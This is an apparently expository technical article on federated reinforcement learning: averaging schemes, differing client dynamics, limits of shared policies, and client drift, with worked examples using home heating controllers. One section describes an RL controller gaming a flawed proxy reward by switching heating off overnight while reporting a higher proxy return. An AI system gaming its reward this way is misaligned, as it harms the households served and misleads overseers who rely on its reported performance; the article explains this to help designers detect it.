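# Robustness of federated reinforcement learning to non-IID clients and misspecified rewards

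## Federated reinforcement learning, differing clients and proxy rewards

Federated reinforcement learning trains one controller on many devices without gathering their data in one place. Each device, or client, runs a learning agent in its own environment and periodically sends the agent's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to a central server. The server averages the parameters and sends the average back. Researchers have tried the method on robot navigation, driving, electric vehicle charging, and building heating and cooling.

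In federated reinforcement learning, clients rarely face the same conditions, so the averaged model may suit none of them. Each agent also maximises a hand-written reward, which is usually a rough proxy for what its designer wanted, so the averaged model may suit every client and still not do what was intended.

### A heating controller as a learning agent

A home heating controller illustrates the parts of a reinforcement learning problem. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, 2026) simulates a 192 m² house in Brussels with a heat pump and a family of five. Every 15 minutes, the controller receives the time, the weather forecast and how far the room is from its comfort limits, then sets the compressor anywhere from off to full power.

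Reinforcement learning models this as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states $s$ (here the readings), a set of actions $a$ (the compressor settings), a distribution over starting states, a reward $r(s,a)$ for each step, and transition probabilities $P(s'|s,a)$, which give the chance of each next state after an action. These probabilities are the environment's dynamics. For a house, they cover how fast it loses heat, how the weather changes and when people open windows.

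A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, with $\gamma$ below 1 so that later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and 15-minute steps, a reward one day away counts about 38% as much as an immediate one. Training searches for a policy with a high expected return, $J(\pi)$.

The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return when the controller starts in state $s$ and follows the policy. The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the controller first takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows the policy afterwards. On a cold evening, the difference between the Q-values of "full power" and "off" reflects both the electricity used in the next quarter of an hour and the extra warmth the next morning.

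Some methods estimate Q and pick the action with the highest estimate. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters $\theta$ directly. They move along the policy gradient, which Xie and Song (2022), in *FedKL*, give in this form:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s)\,\big(Q^{\pi}(s,a)-V^{\pi}(s)\big)\right]$$

The advantage, $Q-V$, is positive when an action's expected return is higher than the policy's average in that state, and the update makes such actions more likely. Actor-critic methods use one network (the actor) to represent the policy and another (the critic) to estimate $Q$.

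All of these methods need a lot of experience. *Employing Federated Learning for Training Autonomous HVAC Systems* (Hagström, Garg and Oliveira, 2024) cites earlier work in which soft actor-critic, one of the more data-efficient algorithms, took more than a year of training to reach acceptable comfort in a building. Fifty houses that pool what they learn collect a year's worth of experience in about a week, which is the main argument for federation.

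### One round of federated averaging

The standard procedure is federated averaging (FedAvg), which researchers first developed for supervised learning. Labbi, Mangold and colleagues (2026), in *On Global Convergence Rates for Federated Softmax Policy Gradient under Heterogeneous Environments*, set out a round for $M$ clients roughly like this:

1. The server broadcasts the current parameters $\theta$ to the clients.
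2. Each client $c$ starts from that copy and makes $H$ local updates, $\theta_c \leftarrow \theta_c + \eta\, g_c(\theta_c)$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $g_c$ is a gradient estimate from the client's own experience.
3. Each client uploads its final $\theta_c$. The temperatures, actions and rewards behind it stay in the house.
4. The server computes the mean, $\theta \leftarrow \frac{1}{M}\sum_c \theta_c$, and the next round begins.

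Hagström and colleagues describe a variant that picks a random fraction of clients each round and weights them by how much data they hold. Labbi and colleagues apply a projection-like correction after the averaging.

With $H = 1$, averaging parameters gives the same result as averaging gradients, so each round is one gradient ascent step on the clients' mean objective. A larger $H$ reduces communication, but clients then compute their later gradients at different parameters. Where their environments differ, each model moves towards its own client's optimum (client drift).

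Agents can combine what they have learned in several ways, and the choice changes the result. *Federated Reinforcement Learning with Environment Heterogeneity* (Jin, Peng and colleagues, 2022) defines QAvg, which averages tables of Q-values, and PAvg, which averages tables of action probabilities. Suppose that in some state house A has Q-values of −4 for heating and −5 for staying off, while house B has −9 and −3. If each house takes its better action, A heats and B does not, so averaging the action probabilities gives a controller that heats half the time in that state. Averaging the Q-values gives −6.5 for heating and −4 for staying off, so a controller that picks the higher value never heats in that state, because house B's preference is stronger.

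When a problem is too large for a table, the server averages neural network parameters instead. This is less exact than averaging tables, because a network with averaged parameters does not generally compute the average of the original networks' outputs. Designers also choose which networks to share. *FedFormer*, a 2022 paper on combining agents' networks, notes that many methods average both policy and critic. Tun, Thwal and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Easy Clients*, average only the actors of their navigating robots and keep each critic local.

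Experience stays local partly to save bandwidth and energy and partly for privacy. A heating log, for example, records when a family sleeps and goes on holiday. Jin and colleagues make the same point about smart-home devices, whose images and audio the service provider often cannot access. The uploaded parameters may still reveal something about the logs, but the server has no direct access to what any controller is doing, which matters when the reward may be wrong.

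### Where the differences between clients come from

Clients are non-IID (not "independent and identically distributed") when their data come from different distributions. In supervised federated learning, the differences are in the datasets. In *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*, Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026) review the usual cases, such as clients that each hold images of only two of the ten digits, or clients whose users have distinct handwriting.

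In reinforcement learning the clients can differ in their dynamics. The simplest thermal model of a building, which Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026), in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, include in their review, has a single indoor temperature $T$, a heat capacity $C$ and a resistance $R$ to heat loss through the walls. Leaving out sunshine and the heat that people give off, it reads

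$$C\,\frac{dT}{dt} = \frac{T_{\text{out}} - T}{R} + \text{heating}.$$

Suppose two houses have the same heat capacity, 5 kWh per degree, and both start at 20 °C with 0 °C outside. The well-sealed house has a thermal resistance of 20 degrees per kW and the draughty one has 5. After eight hours with the heaters off, the sealed house has cooled to 18.5 °C and the draughty one to 14.5 °C, so the same state and action lead to temperatures four degrees apart.

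Labbi and colleagues measure dynamics heterogeneity by the largest such gap over all states, actions and pairs of clients:

$$\varepsilon_P = \max_{s,a}\,\max_{c,c'}\,\|P_c(\cdot|s,a) - P_{c'}(\cdot|s,a)\|_1$$

$\varepsilon_P$ ranges from 0, when the clients' next-state probabilities are identical, to 2, when some action in some state leads two clients to entirely different next states. It does not depend on how far apart those states are. For example, the two houses differ by only about 0.15 °C after one 15-minute step, but $\varepsilon_P$ is already 2 if the model is deterministic and the state records exact temperatures. For smooth physical systems, $\varepsilon_P$ probably overstates the practical difference between clients.

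Clients can also differ in their rewards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Control of Space Heating* (2018) describes the comfort range as extremely subjective and makes the minimum and maximum acceptable temperatures adjustable. A room at 19 °C incurs no penalty in a household whose lower limit is 18 °C, but a two-degree penalty in one whose lower limit is 21 °C. The corresponding measure, $\varepsilon_r$, is the largest difference between two clients' rewards for the same state and action.

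Starting states are a third source of difference between clients. Xie and Song give the example of two identical cars that tend to enter the same road from different entrances. A similar example in heating is a weekend cottage that starts every Friday at 8 °C.

Theoretical papers vary in how much they let clients differ. *Exploration via Exploitation*, a 2026 paper on personalised rewards, observes that most federated reinforcement learning research assumes identical environments. Jin and colleagues let the dynamics differ but give every client the same reward, as do Tun and colleagues. Labbi and colleagues let both dynamics and rewards differ, and so do Mangold, Berthier and Moulines (2025) in *Convergence Guarantees for Federated SARSA with Local Training and Heterogeneous Agents*. A theorem that assumes a shared reward may not hold for households that disagree about comfort.

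Clients' data can also differ because each client's policy affects the data it collects. This does not happen in ordinary supervised federated learning, where a new classifier does not change the photographs on a phone. A heating controller that stops heating at night, however, records only nights when the house is cold and learns nothing new about warm ones. Mangold and colleagues model this as a sampling distribution that depends on the parameters being trained. Even two identical houses can therefore come to collect different data during the $H$ local steps, once chance has made their policies slightly different. The data within one house are also not independent, since each temperature depends on the one before.

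The strength of this effect depends on the algorithm. On-policy methods such as SARSA, which Mangold and colleagues study, learn only from the current policy's behaviour. Off-policy methods such as soft actor-critic can reuse experience from older policies, which weakens their dependence on the current policy. *Finite-Time Analysis of On-Policy Heterogeneous Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists changing behaviour policies, differing environments and client drift as separate difficulties, and a proof has to control all of them at once.

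### True rewards, proxy rewards and gaming

So far the reward has been a given. In practice somebody writes it. For heating it usually takes the form

$$r = -\,\text{energy} - w \times \text{discomfort},$$

where discomfort is the number of degrees outside the comfort limits and $w$ sets the exchange rate between the two. Liebeskind and colleagues cite a review of 79 reinforcement-learning studies that found 68 reward structures with weights chosen by trial. The choice matters a good deal. In their own simulations, three control algorithms at the largest weight tested differed by at most 2% in energy use, while replacing the weighted penalty with a hard comfort limit changed energy use by 7 to 33%.

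The true reward expresses what the designer wants. It is usually not available for training, because nobody can write it down completely or measure it every 15 minutes. The agent instead trains on another function, the proxy reward. Gaming, also called reward hacking, means raising the proxy reward through behaviour that lowers the true reward. DeepMind (2020) defines a similar term, specification gaming, as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome".

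*Active Reinforcement Learning for Robust Building Control* (2023) uses a reward that drops the discomfort penalty whenever the building is empty. This is sensible, and in a simulator the occupancy count can be exact. The reward would be easy to game in a real house, where a sensor has to detect occupancy. If a motion sensor registers nobody when everyone is asleep, the proxy reward has no discomfort penalty at night, and the best policy under it is to turn the heating off at bedtime and reheat just before the family gets up.

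*An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control* (2024) reports a learning agent that beat a rule-based controller on average reward in a simulated data centre, but apparently with more comfort violations, many of them small. The agent found a better trade-off if the reward weights reflect what the operator wants, but it may have been gaming the reward if the weights were a guess. The reward curve alone is not enough to tell which happened.

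### Two meanings of robustness

A federated agent can therefore be "robust" in two senses. In the first, the common policy earns a good average return even though the clients differ. This average objective is $\frac{1}{M}\sum_c J_c(\pi)$, where $J_c$ is the return in client $c$'s environment on whatever reward that client trains on. In the second, the policy earns a good true return even though the rewards it trained on are flawed.

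Even with a perfect reward, a shared policy can fail some clients because their environments differ. If a shared heating controller starts the morning reheat at a fixed hour, a well-sealed house may be warm by breakfast while a draughty one is still cold.

It can also succeed completely in the first sense and fail in the second. Return to the two houses, give both the motion sensor, and suppose that both families want 20 °C all night. Charge one point per kWh of heat and, under the true reward, one point for each degree-hour below 20 °C. With an eight-hour night and an instantaneous reheat in the morning, the thermal model gives these scores:

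| Policy and reward | Sealed house | Draughty house | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold 20 °C, proxy or true reward | −8.0 | −32.0 | −20.0 |
| Heating off overnight, proxy reward | −7.7 | −27.4 | −17.5 |
| Heating off overnight, true reward | −13.9 | −50.5 | −32.2 |

A cooler house leaks less heat, so switching off the heating saves energy in both houses. Because the proxy measures only energy use, the two clients have the same best policy under it for these hours, despite their very different dynamics. Neither could therefore increase its proxy return by leaving the federation and training alone instead of averaging. On the true reward, the same policy scores 12.2 points a night lower than holding the temperature.

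The figures come from a one-equation model of a house, not from measurements of a deployed system, but the mechanism does not depend on the exact numbers. Both clients have the same sensor fault, so their updates push the shared policy in the same direction and the server receives no conflicting updates that could reveal the fault. In some schemes, including Tun and colleagues', clients also report their returns. Here they would report the proxy return, which goes up.

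## What one policy can achieve when environments differ

The most a shared policy can earn depends on the clients' environments, whatever algorithm trains it. Suppose $M$ clients share a reward $r$ and a distribution of starting states, but each client $c$ has its own transition probabilities $P_c$. The best shared policy maximizes the average objective, $J(\pi)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_c J_c(\pi)$. Its average cannot exceed the mean of the clients' individual optima, and it is lower whenever two clients need different actions in the same state.

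$J(\pi)$ is also the expected return of a single agent placed in one of the $M$ environments, chosen at random before the episode starts. The agent stays in that environment until the episode ends, without being told which one it is. *Single-Loop Federated Actor-Critic across Heterogeneous Environments* (2024) calls this a "mixture environment". In the heating example, this is like an installer fitting the same controller in every house without checking whether the house is sealed or draughty.

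In an ordinary Markov decision process, the current state contains all the information from the past that matters for the future. Some optimal policy therefore takes one fixed action in each state and is optimal from every starting state. With a hidden client, the future also depends on which environment was drawn, so these guarantees no longer hold. *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming* (2024), which studies the same objective under another name, points out that a value function no longer measures the value of being in a state, because the model is unknown.

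The mean also depends on the size of each client's rewards, so the policy that maximizes it may not be the best one for most clients. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021) gives an example with two actions, "stay" and "switch". Staying always gives a reward of 0, while switching gives 1 in one environment and $-c$ in the other. If 99 of 100 clients have the first environment and $c$ is 120, always switching is optimal for those 99 but averages −0.21 per step across all 100. A policy that chooses each action half the time averages −0.105. The same can happen when the environments differ in dynamics instead of rewards, if "switch" leads 99 clients to a state with reward 1 and the last client to a state with reward −120.

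### Starting states, coin flips and memory

Jin and colleagues prove that the best common policy can depend on where episodes start. In their example, two clients share a high-reward state, with rewards of up to 1,000, and a low-reward state, where one action has no penalty and the other has a penalty of a point or two. The penalized action takes the second client from the low-reward state to the high-reward one, but has no benefit for the first client. Only the first client can fall from the high-reward state into the low-reward one.

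If episodes start in the lucrative state, only the first client is ever in the barren state, so the best policy never incurs the penalty. If episodes start in the barren state, the second client is there too, and the best policy incurs the penalty at least some of the time. Jin and colleagues add a version in which small leak probabilities make every state reachable from every other, and the best policy still depends on where episodes start.

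The example works because how an agent reached a state is evidence about which client it is in. The same is true of the two houses from the previous section. If every house was at 20 °C at bedtime, a reading of 14.5 °C eight hours later means the house is draughty. If some houses were already cold at bedtime, the same reading could come from either kind of house, and the best time to start reheating may change.

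Labbi and colleagues prove that the best common policy may have to be random. In their example, both clients start in a waiting state that gives no reward. Action $a_0$ moves client 2 to a state that gives a reward of 10 per step forever, but leaves client 1 waiting. Action $a_1$ does the same with the clients swapped. The discount factor is 0.9, so a client that leaves the waiting state on the first step gets a return of $10\times 0.9/(1-0.9)=90$.

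A deterministic policy picks one of the actions and repeats it. One client earns 90 and the other waits for ever, which gives a mean of 45. Now suppose that a policy gives a client probability $q$ of leaving at each step. The value of waiting satisfies $V = 90q + 0.9(1-q)V$, so

$$V(q)=\frac{90\,q}{0.1+0.9\,q}.$$

If the policy takes $a_0$ with probability $p$, client 2 earns $V(p)$ and client 1 earns $V(1-p)$. At $p=\tfrac12$ both earn 81.8, nearly twice the deterministic mean. $V$ rises steeply at first and then flattens, so halving one client's chance of leaving lowers its return by only 8.2 points and raises the other client's from 0 to 81.8. (The formula in the paper gives 73.6 because it double-counts the loss from waiting, but the conclusion is the same.) An even split is the best policy among those that depend only on the current state.

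A policy with memory can do better still by taking $a_0$ first and then $a_1$ if it is still in the waiting state. Client 2 earns 90 and client 1 earns 81, a mean of 85.5. No policy can beat this, because any first action leaves half of the clients in the waiting state on average. The coin flip substitutes for memory here, because an agent that cannot recall what it has tried is better off varying its actions than repeating one that may never work.

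*Learning in Multi-Player Stochastic Games* (2022) gives a general version of this point. When episodes have a fixed length, any randomised policy can be converted into a deterministic one that depends on the time step, with no loss of average reward. So under the average objective, a common policy needs randomness only if it cannot depend on the time step.

Labbi and colleagues give a separate example in which memory improves a policy in a way that randomness cannot. Two clients reach the same state at different times, so the arrival time identifies the client. A policy that takes one action at step 1 and another from step 2 onwards earns a mean of 9.36, while no policy that ignores time earns more than 9.0. The gap is small, but it proves that policies based only on the current state can be suboptimal.

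If a designer wants to maximize the return of the worst-off client instead of the mean return, a clock is not enough, and the policy may also need to randomize. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) describes a case with two possible starting states and two actions that each suit only one of them. An even mix of two other actions guarantees an expected payoff of 0.75 from either state, although neither of those actions alone is optimal from either state. The mix protects against both starting states at once, which no single action does, but this protection has no value when the objective is the mean return.

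In practice, memory may help less than these examples suggest. *Solving Multi-Model MDPs* reports that existing algorithms for history-dependent policies produced worse policies than its own method, which searches only deterministic policies based on the state and the time step. The best history-dependent policy is at least as good as the best policy of this simpler kind, but it is harder to find. For heating, a simple compromise would be to add the last few hours of temperatures to the state, since the rate of cooling indicates how draughty a house is.

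### Finding the best common policy is hard

The best policy for one Markov decision process can be computed efficiently when its states and actions fit in a table, but the best single policy for several such processes generally cannot. *Learning in Multi-Player Stochastic Games* proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether any single policy reaches a given average reward across a set of processes, even if episodes last only three steps. NP-complete problems have no known efficient algorithm, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

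The proof encodes a logical formula made of three-variable clauses, so that a policy can earn full reward in every environment only if the formula can be satisfied. It also shows that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than about seven eighths of the best average reward on every problem.

These are worst-case results, and real clients are probably much more alike than the ones in the proof. But the results suggest that if a simple algorithm like federated averaging converges quickly on every set of clients, it is unlikely to be converging to the best common policy.

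### QAvg and the averaged environment

QAvg is such an algorithm. Client $c$ updates its table of Q-values by

$$Q^c_{t+1}(s,a)=(1-\eta_t)\,Q^c_t(s,a)+\eta_t\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P_c(s'|s,a)\max_{a'}Q^c_t(s',a')\Big].$$

The bracket is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The update moves each entry a fraction $\eta_t$ of the way towards this target. After $H$ updates, the server replaces every client's table with their mean, $\bar Q$. In Jin and colleagues' analysis, the clients use their exact transition probabilities and update every entry, so there is no sampling noise.

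The effect of averaging is easiest to see with $H=1$. All clients start the round with the same table, so the only thing that differs between their updates is $P_c$. The mean of the updates is therefore the same update with

$$\bar P(s'|s,a)=\frac1M\sum_{c}P_c(s'|s,a)$$

in place of $P_c$. The server ends up running ordinary Q-learning in an environment with transition probabilities $\bar P$, which is the averaged environment. Such updates shrink the distance to the correct table by a constant factor, so they converge to the optimal Q-function of that environment, $\bar Q^*$.

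With more local steps the clients' tables move apart between averagings, but the movement in a round is proportional to the step size. Jin and colleagues let the step size fall over time, as $\eta_t=\frac{2}{(1-\gamma)(t+H)}$, so the discrepancy dies away. Their Theorem 2 states that for any finite $H$,

$$\|\bar Q_t-\bar Q^*\|_\infty\le\frac{16\,\gamma H}{(1-\gamma)^3\,(t+H)},$$

where the left-hand side is the largest error in any entry. The limit does not depend on $H$. The bound itself is loose. At $\gamma=0.9$ and $H=4$ it equals $57{,}600/(t+4)$, so if rewards lie between 0 and 1 (and Q-values between 0 and 10) it is uninformative for the first 5,700 or so updates.

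Real clients do not know the transition probabilities and see only sampled transitions. *On the Convergence Rates of Federated Q-Learning across Heterogeneous Environments* (2024) analyses this case and finds that the error can still eventually vanish if the step size suits the length of training. Federated Q-learning can therefore converge even when clients' dynamics differ, but what it converges to is still a problem.

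The mixture environment described earlier draws a client at random once per episode, whereas the averaged environment draws a new one at every step. *Single-Loop Federated Actor-Critic* objects that an averaged environment may match no agent's actual environment. For example, after eight unheated hours, the sealed house is at 18.5 °C and the draughty one at 14.5 °C. A house that is randomly either sealed or draughty in each quarter of an hour almost always ends up between 15.7 and 17.1 °C, because the random draws average out. A controller optimal for this averaged house would plan its morning reheat around temperatures that neither real house has at that hour.

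### What the heterogeneity experiment measured

Jin and colleagues tested how QAvg's result changes as clients become more different. They generated a central environment $P_0$ and five others, $P_1$ to $P_5$, and gave client $k$ the blend $\kappa P_k+(1-\kappa)P_0$. At $\kappa=0$ all clients are identical, and at $\kappa=0.8$ only a fifth of each client's dynamics comes from the common centre. They used two sets of environments, one with random transitions and one based on a small grid with a cliff, where wind strength varied. The table shows the mean return over 16,000 random seeds with $H=4$.

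| $\kappa$ | Random MDPs | Windy cliffs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.42 | 133.97 |
| 0.2 | 35.23 | 133.97 |
| 0.4 | 34.80 | 133.97 |
| 0.6 | 34.14 | 133.96 |
| 0.8 | 33.29 | 133.65 |

The return falls by 6% in the random environments and by 0.2% on the cliffs. The standard errors are at most 0.06, so the decline in the random environments is small but real.

However, these are returns in the noise-free central environment $P_0$, which no client has once $\kappa$ is above 0. Jin and colleagues chose this measure because they could not compute the best common policy, which they needed as a benchmark for the clients' mean return. They used the best policy for $P_0$ instead. The experiment therefore measures how far the clients' differences move QAvg from the best policy for $P_0$. A policy that scores 33.29 in $P_0$ could still do badly for some or all of the five clients.

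Random environments are also a mild test of QAvg. The deviations of five randomly generated clients partly cancel when the server averages them, and they have no particular connection to which action is best. QAvg can do much worse when the environments differ in ways that affect the important choices.

### A policy that earns nothing in any client

Jin and colleagues give a reason to think that the averaged environment is a sensible target even though it is fictitious. Their Lemma 1 states that for every policy and every state,

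$$\frac1M\sum_c V_c^\pi(s)\;\ge\;\bar V^\pi(s),$$

where $V_c^\pi$ is the policy's value in client $c$ and $\bar V^\pi$ is its value in the averaged environment. If this were true, a policy's value in the averaged environment would be a guaranteed minimum for its mean value across clients, and QAvg's limit would be the policy with the highest guaranteed minimum.

The lemma is false. The following counterexample is this reference's own calculation. Two clients have a discount of 0.9 and rewards that depend only on the state, so they share the same reward function. Episodes start in $s_0$.

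- Action A leads from $s_0$ to $s_1$ in client 1, and to $s_2$ in client 2.
- In client 1, $s_1$ leads to a state that pays 0 for ever and $s_2$ leads to a state that pays 1 per step for ever. In client 2 it is the other way round.
- Action B leads in both clients to a state that pays 0.3 per step for ever.

In client 1, action A leads from $s_0$ to $s_1$ and then to the state with reward 0. In client 2, it leads to $s_2$ and then to the same zero-reward state, so A has value 0 in both clients. In the averaged environment, A leads to $s_1$ or $s_2$ with equal probability, and each of these leads to the state with reward 1 with probability one half. Rewards from A start at step 2, so its value there is $\tfrac12\times 0.9^2/(1-0.9)=4.05$. Rewards from B start at step 1, so its value is $0.3\times 0.9/(1-0.9)=2.7$ in both clients and in the averaged environment.

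| Action in $s_0$ | Client 1 | Client 2 | Mean over clients | Averaged environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.05 |
| B | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

QAvg's limit chooses A, because 4.05 is more than 2.7, and earns nothing in either client. B is the best action for both clients, and each would find it by training alone.

The error arises when the server averages the tables. Client 1's own dynamics make $s_1$ worth 0, while client 2's make it worth 9, so the averaged entry is 4.5. Client 1 then computes the value of action A as $0.9\times4.5=4.05$, as if it could start under its own dynamics and continue under client 2's. Client 2 makes the same mistake with $s_2$.

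The published proof fails where it compares powers of the transition matrices. The mean of the squares of real numbers is never less than the square of their mean, but the proof applies this inequality to matrices entry by entry, where it can fail. For example, under action A, the probability of going from $s_0$ to the rewarding state in two steps is 0 in every client, so its mean is 0, but it is one half in the averaged environment.

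The counterexample relies on both clients updating their entries for $s_1$ and $s_2$, as Theorem 2 assumes. If every training episode started in $s_0$ and clients updated only the states they visited, client 2 would never reach $s_1$, and client 1 would gradually pull the shared entry for $s_1$ down to 0. The entry for $s_2$ would fall to 0 in the same way, and B would win. The failure returns if clients sometimes start in those states, or learn about them from a simulator or old logs.

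Jin and colleagues' Lemma 2 survives. It bounds the gap between the two values in both directions:

$$\Big|\frac1M\sum_c V_c^\pi(s)-\bar V^\pi(s)\Big|\le\frac{\gamma\,\kappa_1}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\kappa_1$ is the sum, over all clients, of how far each client's next-state probabilities are from the average, in the worst state and under the worst policy. In the counterexample each client contributes 1, so $\kappa_1=2$ and the bound is 180. Returns cannot exceed 10 with these rewards, so the bound is vacuous.

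The bound is informative only when $\kappa_1$ is below $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$, which is about 0.11 at a discount of 0.9 and 0.01 at 0.99. It also grows with the number of clients, because $\kappa_1$ is a sum. For fifty clients, half of each type, the bound would be 4,500, although they differ from one another no more than the original two. Replacing the sum with a mean, which the proof allows, gives a bound of 90 for any number of clients, which is still nine times the largest possible return.

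Lemma 2 gives QAvg a guarantee when clients are nearly identical. If the gap is at most $b$ for every policy, QAvg's limit is within $2b$ of the best common policy that depends only on the current state, because each of the two policies can be misjudged by up to $b$. Lemma 1 would have given a bound of $b$, so losing it only doubles the bound when clients are very similar. There is no general guarantee for clients that differ more.

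### Policy gradients against federated Q-learning

Labbi and colleagues' waiting-state example also contradicts Lemma 1. In its averaged environment, either action leads to a rewarding state with probability one half, so every policy has a value of 81.8, including the deterministic ones whose true mean is 45. QAvg therefore converges to equal Q-values for the two actions. A controller that picks the action with the higher Q-value has to break the tie, and either choice leaves one client in the waiting state permanently.

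Labbi and colleagues tested whether this matters in training. They compared federated Q-learning with two federated policy-gradient methods, S-FedPG and RS-FedPG. RS-FedPG adds a bonus for keeping the policy random. They used a synthetic environment with random transitions and a 3×3 grid in which the agent looks for a goal, both with a discount factor of 0.95.

The highly heterogeneous versions add two states that give a reward of 1 per step forever, and they have two types of client. In the synthetic environment, two of the four actions move clients of the first type to a rewarding state, and the other two leave them where they are. For the second type, these pairs of actions are swapped. The grid version attaches similar states to the goal. In both environments, both policy-gradient methods learned better common policies than federated Q-learning. The paper plots the results as curves averaged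 over four runs, without giving the final values as numbers.

The experiment confirms that the weakness of deterministic policies affects actual training, but Labbi and colleagues built these environments to resemble their own example. They did not report the same comparison for mildly different clients, where Q-learning may do just as well. They call methods restricted to deterministic policies "provably suboptimal in heterogeneous FRL", which is true for some sets of clients but not when the same action is best for every client.

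Policy gradients probably have a second advantage, which the experiment does not isolate. S-FedPG and RS-FedPG estimate returns from complete trajectories in each client's own environment, so they never count a route that starts in one client and ends in another. In the counterexample to Lemma 1, both clients would measure 0 for A and 2.7 for B, and both gradients would increase the probability of B. Actor-critic methods that also average the critics may lose this advantage, since the server would again be mixing value estimates from incompatible environments.

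## How local training makes clients drift apart

A federation's return can be no higher than that of the best common policy, and local training can keep federated averaging below this limit. The cause is client drift, in which each client's model moves towards its own optimum during the $H$ local steps of a round. Drift does no lasting harm if these movements cancel when the server averages them, but they usually do not cancel exactly, so the average settles away from the common optimum.

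Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019) proved in *SCAFFOLD* that drift slows federated averaging even when every client takes part in every round and computes its exact gradient. Better data or more reliable clients therefore cannot remove the drift.

### Two clients with different curvature

Let the model be a single number $\theta$, and give each of two clients a quadratic loss (in reinforcement learning, the loss would be the negative of the return):

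$$f_1(\theta)=\tfrac12\,\theta^2,\qquad f_2(\theta)=\tfrac12\cdot 4\,(\theta-1)^2.$$

Client 1's loss is lowest at $\theta=0$ and client 2's at $\theta=1$. Their curvatures, 1 and 4, measure how steeply each loss rises away from its optimum. The mean loss is lowest where $\theta+4(\theta-1)=0$, which gives $\theta=0.8$. This is closer to client 2's optimum because client 2's loss rises more steeply.

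Suppose the server starts a round at the right answer, 0.8, and the clients use a step size of 0.1. Their gradients there are equal and opposite, so after one local step client 1 is at 0.72, client 2 is at 0.88, and the average is still 0.8. But client 2 covers 40% of the remaining distance to its optimum at every step, so its gradient shrinks quickly, while client 1 covers only 10% per step and has much further to go. After ten steps the clients are at 0.28 and 0.999, and averaging them moves the server from 0.8 to 0.64.

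In general, after $H$ steps of size $\eta$, a client with curvature $a_c$ has covered a fraction $w_c=1-(1-\eta a_c)^H$ of the distance to its optimum $\theta_c^*$. The average stops changing when the clients' movements cancel, which happens at

$$\bar\theta=\frac{\sum_c w_c\,\theta_c^*}{\sum_c w_c}.$$

With one local step, the weights are 0.1 and 0.4, in proportion to the curvatures, and the fixed point is the true optimum. With ten steps, they are 0.65 and 0.99, and the fixed point is 0.604. As $H$ grows, both weights approach 1 and the fixed point approaches 0.5, the midpoint of the two optima, because long local training discards the information about how much each client loses by moving away from its own optimum. *What Makes Local Updates Effective* (2025) proves more generally that, for quadratic losses, the limit of local training solves a least-squares problem whose weights depend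 on the step size and the number of local steps.

| Step size | Local steps | Fixed point | Mean loss above the optimum | Rounds to close 99% of the gap to the fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.800 | 0 | 17 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.771 | 0.001 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.693 | 0.014 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.604 | 0.048 | 3 |
| 0.1 | unlimited | 0.500 | 0.113 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.778 | 0.001 | 19 |

Mangold, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Refined Analysis of Federated Averaging's Bias and Federated Richardson-Romberg Extrapolation*, show that the bias is roughly proportional to $\eta(H-1)$ when $\eta H$ is small. In this example their approximation is $-0.24\,\eta(H-1)$. It predicts a bias of −0.216 for ten steps of size 0.1, where the exact value is −0.196. (Their exact formula for quadratics has the wrong sign. With the sign reversed, it gives 0.604.)

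They also prove that, for quadratics, the bias vanishes if all clients have the same curvature or the same optimum. With equal curvatures, the midpoint of the two optima is both the fixed point and the best compromise, however far the models move between averaging rounds. With a shared optimum, there is no bias, but convergence can still be slow. *The Limits and Potentials of Local SGD for Distributed Heterogeneous Learning* (2024) gives an example with two parameters, where each client's loss depends on only one of them. Each client can fully optimize its own parameter but doesn't change the other, so the average moves at most halfway to the optimum in each round, even with unlimited local steps.

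### What fewer or smaller local steps cost

Taking fewer or smaller local steps reduces the bias because the clients stay close to the shared model, so their gradients still nearly cancel when the server averages.

Cutting $H$ from 10 to 1 removes the bias in the example, but raises the number of rounds from 3 to 17. Keeping $H$ at 10 and cutting the step size to 0.01 removes most of the bias, but takes 19 rounds, each with ten gradient computations per client. That is worse than taking a single larger step per round. Small local steps make more sense when gradients are noisy, because ten steps average the noise over ten batches of data.

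A client could instead average the gradients from the ten batches and take one step per round, as in mini-batch gradient descent. *The Limits and Potentials of Local SGD* proves that an accelerated form of this method is worst-case optimal among a broad class of algorithms for convex problems, even if the clients share an optimum. The paper conjectures that local steps can beat the mini-batch method when the clients' curvatures are also similar.

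A third option is to lower the step size during training. The early rounds then make fast progress towards a biased fixed point, which moves towards the true optimum as the steps shrink. However, progress is slow in the late rounds.

### Noise, compromise and hostile clients

Client drift is easy to confuse with sampling noise, which arises because a client estimates its gradient from a limited batch of data. In the quadratic example, zero-mean noise would make the server's model fluctuate around 0.604 without changing its mean. The variance of this fluctuation is inversely proportional to the number of clients, but adding more clients of the same two types would leave the mean at 0.604.

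When losses are not quadratic, noise also causes a bias, even among identical clients. Mangold and colleagues prove that this bias shrinks as the number of clients grows. In their logistic regression experiment with ten clients, SCAFFOLD, a correction for drift, corrected the bias from differing clients but not the bias from noisy data. In reinforcement learning, the error bound in *Personalized Federated Reinforcement Learning via Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (2026) similarly has separate terms for drift, for bias in the gradient estimator and for its variance, and only the variance term falls with more clients.

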